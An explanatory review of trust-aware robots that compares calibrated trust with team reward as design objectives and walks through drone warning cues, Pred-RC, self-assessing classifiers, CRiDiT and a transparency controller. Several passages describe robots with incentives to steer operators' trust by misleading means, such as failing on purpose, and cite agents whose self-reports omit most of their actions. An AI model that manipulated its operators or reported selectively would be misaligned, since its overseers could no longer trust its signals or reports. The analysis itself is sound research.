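# Calibrated trust versus team reward as the objective of trust-aware robots

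## Two things a trust-aware robot can be built to achieve

A trust-aware robot estimates how much the person working with it trusts it and uses that estimate to choose its actions. Interest in these robots grew out of older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, where people sometimes left automation running when they should have stopped it and sometimes refused to use automation that worked well. A robot that could detect either mistake as it happened might correct it, for instance by showing what it can do or warning about what it can't. Designers have given these robots two different goals. One is to match the person's trust to how well the robot performs. The other is to maximize the joint score of the person and the robot, using trust as a means. The two goals often call for the same behavior, and papers in the field do not always distinguish them.

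In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied people working with a robot arm to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The person sees which object the robot is reaching for and either lets it continue or steps in and picks up the object. The team earns 3 points if the robot clears the glass, loses 9 if the robot drops it, and gets nothing if the person steps in.

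### Trust, reliability and reliance

The operator is the person at the table, who decides whether to depend on the robot. Reliability is the actual probability that the robot succeeds at a given task under given conditions, in this case moving the glass without breaking it. Trust is the operator's attitude toward the robot, or their estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Reliance is the act of standing back and letting the robot work instead of stepping in. Chen and colleagues' robot could handle every object on the table, but people new to it stopped it from taking the glass. Although its reliability was high, they did not rely on it because their trust was low.

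Whether an operator should rely on the robot depends on the stakes as well as on trust. If the operator puts the robot's chance of success at p, letting it take the glass is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9 points on average, which is positive only when p is above 3/4. With the can, a success gains 2 points and a failure loses 4, so the break-even point is 2/3. Dropping a bottle loses no points, so any chance of success is good enough. An operator who gives the robot a 70% chance with every object should therefore stop it from taking the glass and let it take everything else.

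The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable to it. Lee and See insist on the word "attitude" to distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behavior. Workload, lack of time or the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand can all change reliance without changing trust.

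Lee and See use Parasuraman and Riley's terms for two kinds of inappropriate reliance, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capability. Over-trust, which exceeds that capability, tends to produce misuse, and under-trust tends to produce disuse.

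People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe how people often assume that an unfamiliar machine is perfect, then trust it much less after its first visible error. The newcomers at the table started out trusting the robot too little.

### The objectives as formulas

Write T for the operator's trust, expressed as the probability of success that the operator would assign to the robot, and q for the robot's reliability. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. A robot built for calibrated trust follows the policy that

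minimizes E[ Σₜ |Tₜ − qₜ| ],

which is the expected gap between trust and reliability, added up over the steps t of the task. A robot built for team reward follows the policy that

maximizes E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ, hₜ) ],

where r is the score the team receives when the world is in state x, the robot does a and the human does h. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less.

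Trust is not part of the score and affects it only through h, because an operator with little trust steps in more often. Suppose the robot succeeds with the glass 80% of the time. Whether an operator believes the rate is 80% or 99%, they will stand back if they weigh the points correctly, and the team can expect 12 × 0.8 − 9 = 0.6 points. A robot built for team reward therefore gains nothing here by correcting the operator who believes 99%, while a robot built for calibration would try to reduce that operator's error of 0.19.

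Published systems use variants of both formulas. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) gave their robot an extra reward at every step for the overlap between the operator's beliefs about its capabilities and its actual capabilities. For an action that either succeeds or fails, the overlap is min(T, q) + min(1 − T, 1 − q), which equals 1 − |T − q|, so a larger overlap means a smaller gap. Their robot also earned reward for the task, so it combines the two designs. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) start from discounted team reward and show how a designer could add a bonus whenever trust moves toward a chosen level. This produces calibrated trust only if the designer sets that level equal to the robot's reliability.

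Calibration is the more common recommendation. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, want robots to promote trust that matches the robots' skills and to avoid over-trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call calibration the dominant framing of AI-assisted decision making, but object that it assumes a decision problem with a settled right answer. People who write planning software commonly use team reward. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) names team performance as its robot's primary objective, and *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) derives a decision aid that uses a model of when people trust it to directly optimize the combined accuracy of the human and the AI.

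Maximizing trust itself, or E[ Σₜ Tₜ ], is a third goal that is easily confused with either of these. A robot with this goal benefits from every increase in trust, including increases that lead the operator to trust it more than its reliability warrants. It may also sacrifice team reward to raise trust. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of a robot likely to drop the glass, the trust-maximizing policy earned less than the reward-maximizing policy. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes another target, trust that is good enough for the mission. Reaching it can mean raising trust, lowering it, or handing more control to the human so that the task requires less trust.

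A paper's vocabulary doesn't reliably show which goal its system has. Chen and colleagues write that their robot calibrates trust, and it does tend to move trust toward its real abilities, but its objective doesn't reward narrowing the gap between the two. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) also blurs the distinction, by measuring miscalibration as the reward a team loses through following wrong opinions. On that measure a false belief doesn't matter until it changes a decision, so the operator who believes 99% would count as no worse calibrated than the one who believes 80%.

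### Trust as a hidden state

The robot cannot observe trust directly, whichever goal the designer picks, so designers usually model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a problem by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. In a POMDP, the robot cannot observe part of the state, so it keeps a probability for each value the hidden part might have and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. In the table-clearing task, the robot sees which objects remain and estimates the operator's trust from the operator's interventions.

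Suppose the robot initially treats high and low trust as equally likely, and assumes that operators with high trust let it take the glass 90% of the time and those with low trust 30% of the time. If the operator stands back, the probability of high trust rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the operator steps in, it falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. The robot would learn much less by reaching for a bottle, because nearly everyone lets it take a bottle.

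The 90% and the 30% come from a trust-behavior model, a rule for what the operator does at each level of trust. Chen and colleagues use a smooth version of the break-even calculation. The probability that the operator stands back is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is the number of points the operator expects from letting the robot proceed. With the glass, an operator who gives the robot a 75% chance of success expects 0 points and stands back half the time. The probability of standing back is 86% if the operator gives the robot a 90% chance, and 14% at a 60% chance.

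The other half is a trust dynamics model, a rule for how trust changes after the robot succeeds or fails. Guo, Yang and Shi use one that keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and takes α/(α + β) as the expected level of trust. If both totals are 4, trust is 0.5. If a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β, one success would raise trust from 0.5 to 5/9, or about 0.56, and one failure instead would lower it to 4/10, or 0.4.

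With both rules, the robot can plan ahead. It can calculate that an easy success now will raise trust, that higher trust will make an intervention at the glass less likely, and how many points that is worth. The plan is only as good as the two rules, which researchers have to estimate from data on people. There is some evidence that data on behavior alone is enough. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* compares trust estimates based only on operators' actions with the trust those operators reported, and finds that the two correspond.

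### What an operator can judge well or badly

A single number for trust hides the fact that an operator has several things to get right.

Trust can be calibrated to the robot's general reliability, meaning how often it succeeds overall. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes a case where trust was badly calibrated in this sense. In its unreliable-robot scenario, only 33.4% of tasks succeeded, yet mean trust reached 73.2, the highest of any scenario. The operators were simulated, so the result shows what a plausible set of rules can produce rather than how people behave.

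Another is which particular tasks the robot will fail. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it tracks the capabilities of a machine's separate functions and not just those of the whole machine. Specific trust can raise the score considerably even when general trust is already perfect. Suppose the robot reaches for 100 wine glasses and would drop the 20 with wet stems. Two operators both believe, correctly, that it succeeds 80% of the time, and both stop it 20 times. The one who has noticed the wet stems stops it at the right 20 and earns 80 × 3 = 240 points. The other stops it at random, lets through 64 successes and 16 failures on average, and earns 192 − 144 = 48. Never stopping the robot would have earned 60. The calibration formula captures this difference only if q is the robot's reliability with the glass at hand. If q is the robot's average reliability, both operators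 have a gap of zero.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) name these two failings separately in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment. Reliance loss is what the team loses because that level is too high or too low, and discrimination loss is what it loses because the person follows the AI on the wrong occasions. All 192 points between the two operators are discrimination loss. The distinction also helps make sense of experiments where human-AI teams do worse than the AI alone. A count of people's errors often shows that most of the damage came from accepting wrong advice, even though the overall result suggests that they rely on the AI too little.

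The operator can also misjudge what the robot is trying to achieve. Lee and See list three bases of trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and its purpose, or why it exists. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, tested whether people judge intention separately from capability. They asked 400 people online to decide, over a series of missions, whether to leave a simulated drone in charge or give up points to take over. The drones differed in capability, and some took high risks for large rewards while others avoided risk. After watching their drone search for targets, participants decided whether to trust it with mapping and fire-fighting, this time without seeing the results. Overall trust was not enough to predict who would delegate, because people also used their separate estimates of the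 drone's capability and intention. Xie and colleagues conclude that calibrating overall trust alone is not enough. Only survey points and a small bonus were at stake, but the design separates judgments of capability and intention that a single trust score combines.

An operator judges a robot's general reliability, which tasks it will fail, and its goal. A robot can improve one of these judgments while leaving another unchanged or making it worse, so each system described below needs to be checked against all three.

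### Steering

Steering means changing an operator's beliefs or choices with signals or actions chosen for their effect rather than their accuracy. A robot that displays "80%" because it succeeds 80% of the time is informing the operator, but if it displays whatever number will make the operator stand back, it is steering, even if that number is correct.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe a test for whether a system has an incentive to do this. A system has an instrumental control incentive over something when a path runs from the system's actions, through that thing, to its reward. In a robot that plans for team reward with a model of trust, the path runs from the robot's action to the operator's trust, then to the operator's choice, and then to the reward. The designer has put this incentive there deliberately. An incentive does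 not guarantee the behavior, since a weak planner may never find the opportunity, and a robot that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from trust it could use later. Planning further ahead gives the robot more opportunities to act on the incentive.

A robot built for calibration also has an incentive to change trust, but its reward peaks when the operator's estimate is correct. This reward constrains the operator's final belief but not how the robot produces it, so the robot could use misleading means to bring the operator to a correct estimate.

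Steering is broader than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues find no agreed definition of manipulation, and they sort the existing accounts by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Steering does not have to be covert or harmful, and it can leave the operator with a more accurate estimate than before. It can also correct one judgment while making another less accurate. If a robot drops a bottle on purpose, an operator who sees this may rightly think the robot less reliable than before, without realizing that the drop was deliberate.

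## A drone that warns operators who rely on it too much

One way to correct an operator who trusts a robot too much is to show a warning when the operator relies on it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tried this with a simulated drone that inspects roads for potholes. The operator flies the drone along a route and at each checkpoint picks either "Auto", which leaves the inspection to the drone, or "Manual", which means the operator examines the road image. If the operator keeps picking Auto when a person would do better, the system gives a trust calibration cue, a signal meant to make the operator reconsider how much to rely on the drone.

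### Inferring over-trust from a choice

Asking operators how much they trust a robot interrupts their work, so Okamura and Yamada infer the answer from what operators choose. Write T and q for trust and reliability, as before. Let m be the operator's own chance of a correct inspection by hand, and m̂ the operator's estimate of m. The definitions are

over-trust: T > m̂ and m > q

under-trust: T < m̂ and m < q.

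An over-trusting operator thinks the drone is the better inspector when it is the worse one. The system can't observe T or m̂, but if operators pick whichever inspector they think is better, picking Auto implies T > m̂ and picking Manual implies T < m̂. The designer still has to supply the comparison of m with q. Okamura and Yamada assumed that the drone would be better in good weather and the person better in bad weather, and the participants' results matched this assumption.

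This standard differs from the gap |T − q|. Suppose the drone is right 50% of the time in a storm and the operator would be right 86% of the time by hand. An operator who estimates the drone's accuracy at 80% and their own at 85% is wrong about the drone by 0.3, but picks Manual, so the system detects nothing. An operator who correctly estimates the drone's accuracy at 50% but underestimates their own at 40% picks Auto and counts as over-trusting. The system detects choices that make a correct inspection less likely, regardless of the beliefs behind them. In that respect, it is closer to a robot built for team reward than its name suggests.

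The system marks every checkpoint where the operator picks Auto while m > q. It gives a cue when the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two are marked, so a single bad choice does not trigger one. In a storm, the sequence Auto, Manual, Auto triggers a cue at the third checkpoint, but Auto, Manual, Manual, Auto does not trigger one at the fourth because neither of the previous two checkpoints is marked.

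Okamura and Yamada compared four cues: a red warning triangle, a tone that falls from 400 to 250 Hz, a cartoon drone whose eyes show its state, and a text balloon that reads "This choice might not be a good idea." Each cue came right after the operator clicked Auto.

### What happened when the weather turned

Participants read in the instructions that people inspect correctly by hand about 75% of the time, and that the drone was very reliable but its reliability could vary with the weather. For six checkpoints the sky was clear and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the screen darkened, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. An indicator at the bottom of the screen always showed every participant the drone's current reliability. People inspecting by hand were right 86% of the time and did no worse in the storm, so Manual was always the better choice once it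 began.

Of 194 people recruited online, 78 flew the drone off the route and ran out of time. The analysis covers the 116 who inspected at least 15 checkpoints, in five groups of 18 to 29. Losing 40% of the recruits weakens the comparison, because the groups may no longer be balanced as they were when people were randomly assigned. The storm figures below come from the 10th to 15th checkpoints.

| Group | Picked Manual, clear sky | Picked Manual, storm | Sensitivity, storm | Accuracy, storm |
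|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Text | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Cartoon | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Without a cue, people used the drone almost as much in the storm as under a clear sky. Their rate of picking Manual rose from 15% to 22%, which was not a statistically significant change. All four groups with cues picked Manual significantly more often in the storm than under a clear sky. During the storm, though, only the text group picked Manual significantly more often than the group without cues.

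Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the reports separate potholes from clean road. It is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and guessing scores 0. A team that reports 58% of real potholes and raises a false alarm on 42% of clean stretches scores about 0.4, and one with rates of 68% and 32% scores about 0.9. The text group had significantly higher sensitivity than the group without cues (p = 0.04). Its plain accuracy was also higher, at 0.72 against 0.60, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups (p = 0.18).

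How often people picked Manual is enough to explain these accuracy figures, so better performance in this experiment is no evidence that anyone judged the drone better. If inspections by hand are right 86% of the time and the drone's 50%, a group that picks Manual 22% of the time should score 0.22 × 0.86 + 0.78 × 0.50 = 0.58, and a group that picks it 63% of the time should score 0.73. The observed scores were 0.60 and 0.72. An operator who refused Auto throughout the storm would have done best, at 0.86, without considering the drone's reliability at all.

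### Why the reliability indicator was not enough

The group without cues could see the storm, hear the thunder and read the drone's falling reliability on the screen. Okamura and Yamada note that their result conflicts with earlier studies, in which a continuous display of a machine's confidence helped people calibrate their trust. They explain this with a four-stage model in which people perceive information, understand it, predict what follows and then adapt. Participants without cues may have perceived the indicator without working out what it meant for their choice, whereas a cue that follows a click on Auto is easy to connect with that click. They think the participants without cues would have adapted in a longer experiment.

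The experiment also made the indicator's meaning hard to learn. Participants never saw the correct answer for any checkpoint. After picking Auto, they saw the drone's verdict next to the road image for three seconds and could check it by eye. But participants who always picked Auto got no practice at inspecting by hand, so they had little to compare the drone's verdicts with.

Time pressure may also explain why some participants picked Auto in the storm. They may have known that the drone was unreliable and wanted to save time, but the system would still have classified them as over-trusting. Okamura and Yamada allowed 510 seconds for 22 checkpoints. They expected each flight between checkpoints to take 10 seconds, each automatic inspection 10 and each manual one 15, so doing everything by hand would take 22 × 25 = 550 seconds. Okamura and Yamada reply that people with cues switched to Manual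 even though it was slower. This shows that a cue can outweigh time pressure, but time pressure may still have influenced the people without cues. For future versions, they suggest multiplying m by a factor for the operator's willingness to do the job by hand.

Together, the indicator and a conspicuous storm were not enough to change most people's choices within nine checkpoints. Every group had the indicator, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made.

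### Whether a warning informs or directs

The most effective cue was the message "This choice might not be a good idea," which contained the least information about the drone. It gave no success rate or reason, and it was about the quality of the operator's decision rather than the machine. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked because it was the only cue to mention the choice, and so pointed to the next action. The falling tone, which they designed to convey low confidence in the machine, had less effect, although the thunder and the sound of the drone may have masked it.

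Operators can still infer from the text that q is below 0.75 if they expect to be right 75% of the time by hand and take the warning to mean that the drone is currently worse than a person. But they can't tell whether the drone is right 70% of the time or 10% of the time, and the difference matters when the task changes. Suppose each correct inspection earns 1 point and each manual inspection loses 0.4 points for the operator's time. In the storm, Manual is now worth 0.86 − 0.4 = 0.46 points and Auto is worth 0.50. An operator who has learned only not to press Auto in a storm can't work out that Auto has become the better choice, because they don't know that the drone is right half the time.

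Benk and Sokol use a definition under which trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They note that researchers usually test for this by varying how good a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. In the drone experiment, reliability fell for everyone, and the people without cues barely responded. The cue changed the other groups' choices. The drone's reliability helped cause the cue, but only through the designer's judgment that m was greater than q. If that judgment were wrong, an operator who obeyed the cue would make the wrong choice. Because Okamura and Yamada measured choices, not trust, we don't know whether any participant's estimate of the drone moved from 90% toward 50%.

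Okamura's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), reports two further experiments that bear on whether people learned from the cues or only obeyed them. The first repeated the pothole task with 70 people and three spells of weather, each with eight checkpoints. Two of the four groups received the text cue, which now also appeared when people did too much by hand. When the weather went from good to bad and back to good, people with cues picked Manual 19%, then 50%, then 22% of the time. Those without cues hardly varied, at 23%, 28% and 26%. The people with cues returned to Auto when the weather improved, so they had not simply learned to avoid it. Cues appeared at only 10% to 20% of the checkpoints analyzed in the last spell, which suggests that these people had linked their choice to the weather or the indicator.

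Other participants began in a storm, had one clear spell and then met a second storm. Even the group without cues improved, picking Manual 46% of the time in the first storm and 63% in the second, compared with 45% and 71% for the group with cues. Okamura attributes this improvement to the 16 inspections before the second storm. Participants without cues learned most of the same lesson from experience, but more slowly. To separate learning from obedience, an experimenter could switch the cues off and see whether the better choices last, or give a wrong cue and see whether people follow it. Okamura kept the cues on to the end and analysed choices and performance, but not participants' beliefs about the drone's success rate.

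In the other experiment, 32 people flew a drone along a 10-kilometer course and could take over from the autopilot at any time. This time, people usually erred by trusting the autopilot too little. In the first spell of good weather, people without cues steered by hand 67% of the time, although the indicator showed that the autopilot was reliable. They strayed an average of 3.51 meters from the course, farther than the autopilot alone (2.72 meters) or a separate group that always steered by hand (3.06 meters). People with cues averaged 2.39 meters, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). In a questionnaire, 40% of participants reported taking over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course, so they seem to have judged it by its movements rather than by the indicator.

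Okamura kept the wording of this cue indirect so that people would reconsider their decision rather than follow the cue blindly. Indirect wording may soften an instruction, but it gives the operator no more information about the drone. Okamura also describes the component that issues cues as having no identity that users can observe, and reasons that users' trust in it is therefore not a problem. But operators who don't know that something is judging their choices can't learn how often it is wrong. They may stop over-trusting the drone and start over-trusting the warnings. This did no harm in the experiments, where Okamura set the drone's reliability and had measured how well people did by hand, but on a real road both would be estimates.

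The text cue is partly steering, in the sense of using signals chosen for their effect. The rule that triggers it is meant to track whether the person would inspect better than the drone, which is a fact. But Okamura chose the text over the other cues for the second experiment because it had changed behavior the most.

### Pred-RC: when to show the machine's confidence

A cue can also be a number, such as an AI's confidence. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) present Pred-RC, a system that decides for each task whether to show people that number. They object that the drone's rule only counts wrong choices and doesn't account for which tasks a person has seen the machine succeed or fail at. Someone who has watched the machine fail on one kind of image may reasonably avoid it for that kind and still use it for others.

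Participants worked through 60 CAPTCHAs, the images of distorted characters that websites use to keep out automated programs. For each one, they either left the image to an AI or typed the characters themselves. The AI had been trained on two of the four styles of image and was worse at the other two. Fukuchi and Yamada chose the mix of styles so that the AI would be right half the time overall.

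For each image, let q be the AI's estimated chance of success, r₁ the predicted probability that the person will leave the image to the AI if its confidence is on display, and r₀ the same probability if it is not. Pred-RC shows the confidence when

|r₀ − q| − |r₁ − q| > θ.

The left side is how much closer the display is expected to bring the person's reliance to the AI's chance of success. With θ = 0, Pred-RC shows the confidence whenever that helps at all, and a higher θ means fewer displays. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, but the accompanying explanation and the worked case fit this version.)

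In one case from the experiment, q was 0.854, r₁ was 0.657 and r₀ was 0.349. Hiding the confidence would have left a gap of 0.505 and showing it a gap of 0.197, an improvement of 0.308, so Pred-RC showed it. The participant correctly chose the AI. If r₀ had been 0.80 and r₁ 0.60, the gap would have been 0.054 with the confidence hidden and 0.254 with it shown. Pred-RC would then have hidden it, because seeing it would have made the person less likely to choose an AI that would probably succeed.

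Pred-RC thus gives people information about the machine, but selects it by its expected effect on their choice. Fukuchi and Yamada chose which number to display on a similar basis. They had considered showing the estimated chance of success, but in a pilot the raw confidence score calibrated reliance better. In the case above, the screen therefore showed a confidence of 0.63, while the system estimated the chance of success at 0.854. Some comments in the experiment suggest that people may learn to correct for a display that is consistently off. One participant had noticed that the AI usually succeeded when its confidence was above 50%.

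The predictions r₀ and r₁ come from a neural network that takes in the person's history with the AI. Fukuchi and Yamada trained it on the choices of 151 people who saw the AI's confidence on randomly selected images, and it predicted up to 81.6% of choices correctly. They then tested Pred-RC on 52 new people. They measured reliance with an F-score, which is high when people leave to the AI most of the images it would get right and few that it would get wrong. As displays became rarer, the score fell with random displays but stayed about level with Pred-RC, and the difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.007). The random group was the 151 people whose data had trained the network, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two methods.

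This experiment gives better evidence than the drone experiment that people learned something about the machine. Of the 45 participants who left comments, 21 mentioned using visual features, such as a blue background, to decide whether they or the AI should handle an image. They were judging which tasks the AI would fail, which people in the drone experiment didn't need to do because a storm lowered the drone's reliability at every checkpoint. The network that predicted participants' choices sometimes relied too heavily on the same features. It predicted that one participant would leave a blue image to the AI about 96% of the time, whether or not the confidence was displayed, even though this person had just watched the AI fail several times. The participant typed the answer by hand, although the AI would have read the image correctly.

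Matching reliance to success probability is also a questionable target when people can do the task well themselves. People in the experiment were right 84.4% of the time when they typed the characters. If the AI has a 70% chance of reading some image correctly, a person who leaves such images to it 70% of the time will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.844 = 74% of the time, while one who always types will be right 84.4% of the time. By Pred-RC's measure, the first person is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 0.7. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that Pred-RC leaves out human ability. The drone's rule includes it, but ignores the size of the difference between the person's ability and the machine's.

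### Machines that assess themselves

Any cue of this kind depends on predicting when the machine is likely to fail. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how much the quality of those predictions matters, using an image classifier instead of a robot. Participants saw 50 pictures of animals and vehicles per session. For each picture, the classifier displayed "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture themselves. After each decision, they saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated their trust in the classifier.

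The participants were 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also work, with eight in each of two rounds. Everyone worked with two versions of the classifier, both 80% accurate. One version used the probability it assigned to its chosen label as its confidence, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other got its confidence from a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

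In the first round, people reported about 34% more trust in the version with learned self-assessment. Per session, they took over unnecessarily 4.1 times instead of 9.4 and let 2.4 errors through instead of 4.75. Team accuracy was 95% instead of 90%, which roughly matches the errors let through (2.4 out of 50 is 4.8%). In the second round, trust was about 52% higher with that version, and both kinds of reliance error were again less frequent.

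Higher trust ratings alone do not show better calibration, a limit that *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out in much research on trust. The classifier was 80% accurate in both versions, but Warmsley and colleagues do not compare the ratings with that figure, so the rise could have taken trust closer to the classifier's reliability or past it. They regard the rise as a byproduct of calibration, and the fall in both kinds of error does support the view that people relied on the classifier more appropriately. But a participant who obeyed every message would show the same pattern, because following accurate messages reduces both kinds of error.

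The "I Need Assistance" message also depended partly on what the participant was likely to do. In the first round, the classifier sent it when its confidence fell below a threshold. The threshold started at 50%, dropped five points when the participant ignored a request, and rose five points when the participant stepped in without one. In the second round, a trained network used the machine's confidence and the participant's predicted trust to predict whether the participant would step in, and timed the requests accordingly. Both versions of the classifier adapted in this way, so the experiment tests the effect of better self-assessment and does not show whether estimating trust added anything.

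*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) found a smaller change in trust with a simulated delivery robot. Supervisors who received the robot's reports of its self-confidence completed more deliveries on average than those who didn't, but reported only slightly more trust. The paper interprets the small increase as a sign that the reports adjusted people's expectations to what the robot could do, since mere reassurance would have raised trust without improving the work.

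Software agents that carry out long tasks and then summarize their own work can leave much more out of their self-reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) finds that such reports referred to only about 9% of the actions the agents took. Even if a report describes the result correctly, an operator may have little basis for judging how the agent reached it or whether it would succeed next time.

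### CRiDiT: computing the gap during use

The most literal attempt to run a calibration objective on live data is Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, a testbed built around a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal work. At every step t it computes

Δₜ = Hₜ − Mₜ,

where H is an estimate of the user's trust and M an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. The sign shows the direction of the error. If Δ is above a threshold, the user counts as over-trusting, and if it is below minus the threshold, as under-trusting. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial and 0.08 for hiring, on the reasoning that riskier work needs a quicker response.

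Both scores are loose proxies for the quantities they represent. H depends mostly on whether the user accepted the chatbot's last answer, with a weight of about 85%, and only slightly on the user's ratings. M comes from a human observer, hidden from the user, who injected faults or improvements and scored how serious they were. M started at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Users' initial trust averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began with a verdict of under-trust.

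Ding and colleagues tested the system on 15 people over 144 steps to see how the testbed behaved, not to establish whether its warnings work. There was no control group, and the observer chose when to intervene. In one session, after two injected faults, M had fallen to 0.492 while H stood at 0.876, a gap of +0.384. Once the participant had seen and rated the faulty answer, H dropped to 0.650 and the gap to +0.158. Much of the apparent over-trust arose because the system lowered M before the participant had seen the fault.

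When users over-trusted the chatbot, CRiDiT displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." On its own, this message left H unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. The drone's text cue was just as vague about reliability, but it came after a particular choice and questioned it, while CRiDiT's warning would have been equally true at any moment. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this is why one worked and the other didn't.

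The thresholds did not work as intended. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the fewest alarms, on 64% of steps against 82% for financial tasks, because their gaps happened to be smaller. CRiDiT's policy of explaining more when users over-trust the system also did badly. Explanations that added information without correcting anything raised users' trust on three of four over-trust steps and narrowed the gap on only one. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six steps where the observer used them, but H rose on three of them. The gap shrank because M rose, which happened because the testbed counts every correction as evidence that the system is trustworthy.

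A robot that minimizes the gap between trust and reliability can likewise change either what the operator believes or how well it performs. Improving its performance is a legitimate way to close the gap, provided the score measures performance. In CRiDiT, the score depended on how an observer labeled each event, so the gap could close without the user learning anything about the machine. Ding and colleagues conclude that a calibration system should keep the evidence behind each score, because the difference between two scores doesn't show which one needs correcting.

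## Two controllers that adjust what the operator is told

The drone and CRiDiT add a warning when someone seems to rely on a machine too much. A controller can also continuously adjust how a machine communicates, by varying the level of detail or the tone. Two groups published controllers of this kind in 2020. One measured success by the seconds saved, and the other by how well drivers' trust matched what their car could do.

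### Choosing armor on a robot's advice

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues ran simulated reconnaissance missions online. In each mission, participants searched 15 buildings as fast as they could, and each building had a 50% chance of containing gunmen. Before entering a building, they chose between heavy armor, which made the search take 7 seconds, and light armor, which made it take 3. Participants who wore light armor and met gunmen lost another 20 seconds recovering from the injury. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armor to wear. It was right 70% of the time, though participants didn't know this, and was as likely to miss gunmen as to raise a false alarm.

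The controller could present the recommendation at three levels of transparency, meaning how much information came with it. At low transparency, the screen showed whether the robot had detected gunmen and which armor it recommended. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had registered. High transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could examine for themselves.

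The times determine how much the advice is worth. When the robot recommends light armor, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average. Heavy armor takes only 7. A light-armor recommendation is worth following only if it is right more than 80% of the time. A heavy-armor recommendation is worth following if it is right more than 20% of the time, because wearing light armor among gunmen costs so much. The average times in seconds are:

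| What the operator does | Robot recommends light | Robot recommends heavy | All buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Always wears heavy armor | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Spots every mistake the robot makes | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

An operator who knew only that the robot was right 70% of the time should therefore wear heavy armor everywhere. Their general trust would be perfectly calibrated, but the robot's advice would be useless to them. To average less than 7 seconds, an operator has to judge which recommendations are wrong, and the sensor bar and images are meant to help with that.

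### Estimating trust and workload

More information takes longer to read, so Akash and colleagues model the operator's workload as well as trust. Their POMDP has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either low or high. The system infers trust from whether the operator follows the recommendation (compliance) and workload from how long the operator takes to decide (response time). They assume that trust affects only compliance and workload affects only response time.

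Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people, each of whom completed one mission at each level of transparency. They had recruited 221 but dropped 25 who took more than about 40 seconds over some decision, suspecting that they weren't paying attention. In the fitted model, 87% of people start with high trust. Those with high trust follow the recommendation 98% of the time, and those with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time. Leaving aside any change in trust between buildings, a single rejection cuts the estimated probability of high trust from 87% to

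0.871 × 0.021 / (0.871 × 0.021 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 12%.

The trust state is therefore almost the same as the operator's latest choice. An operator who has a low opinion of the robot but wears heavy armor to be safe counts as trusting it.

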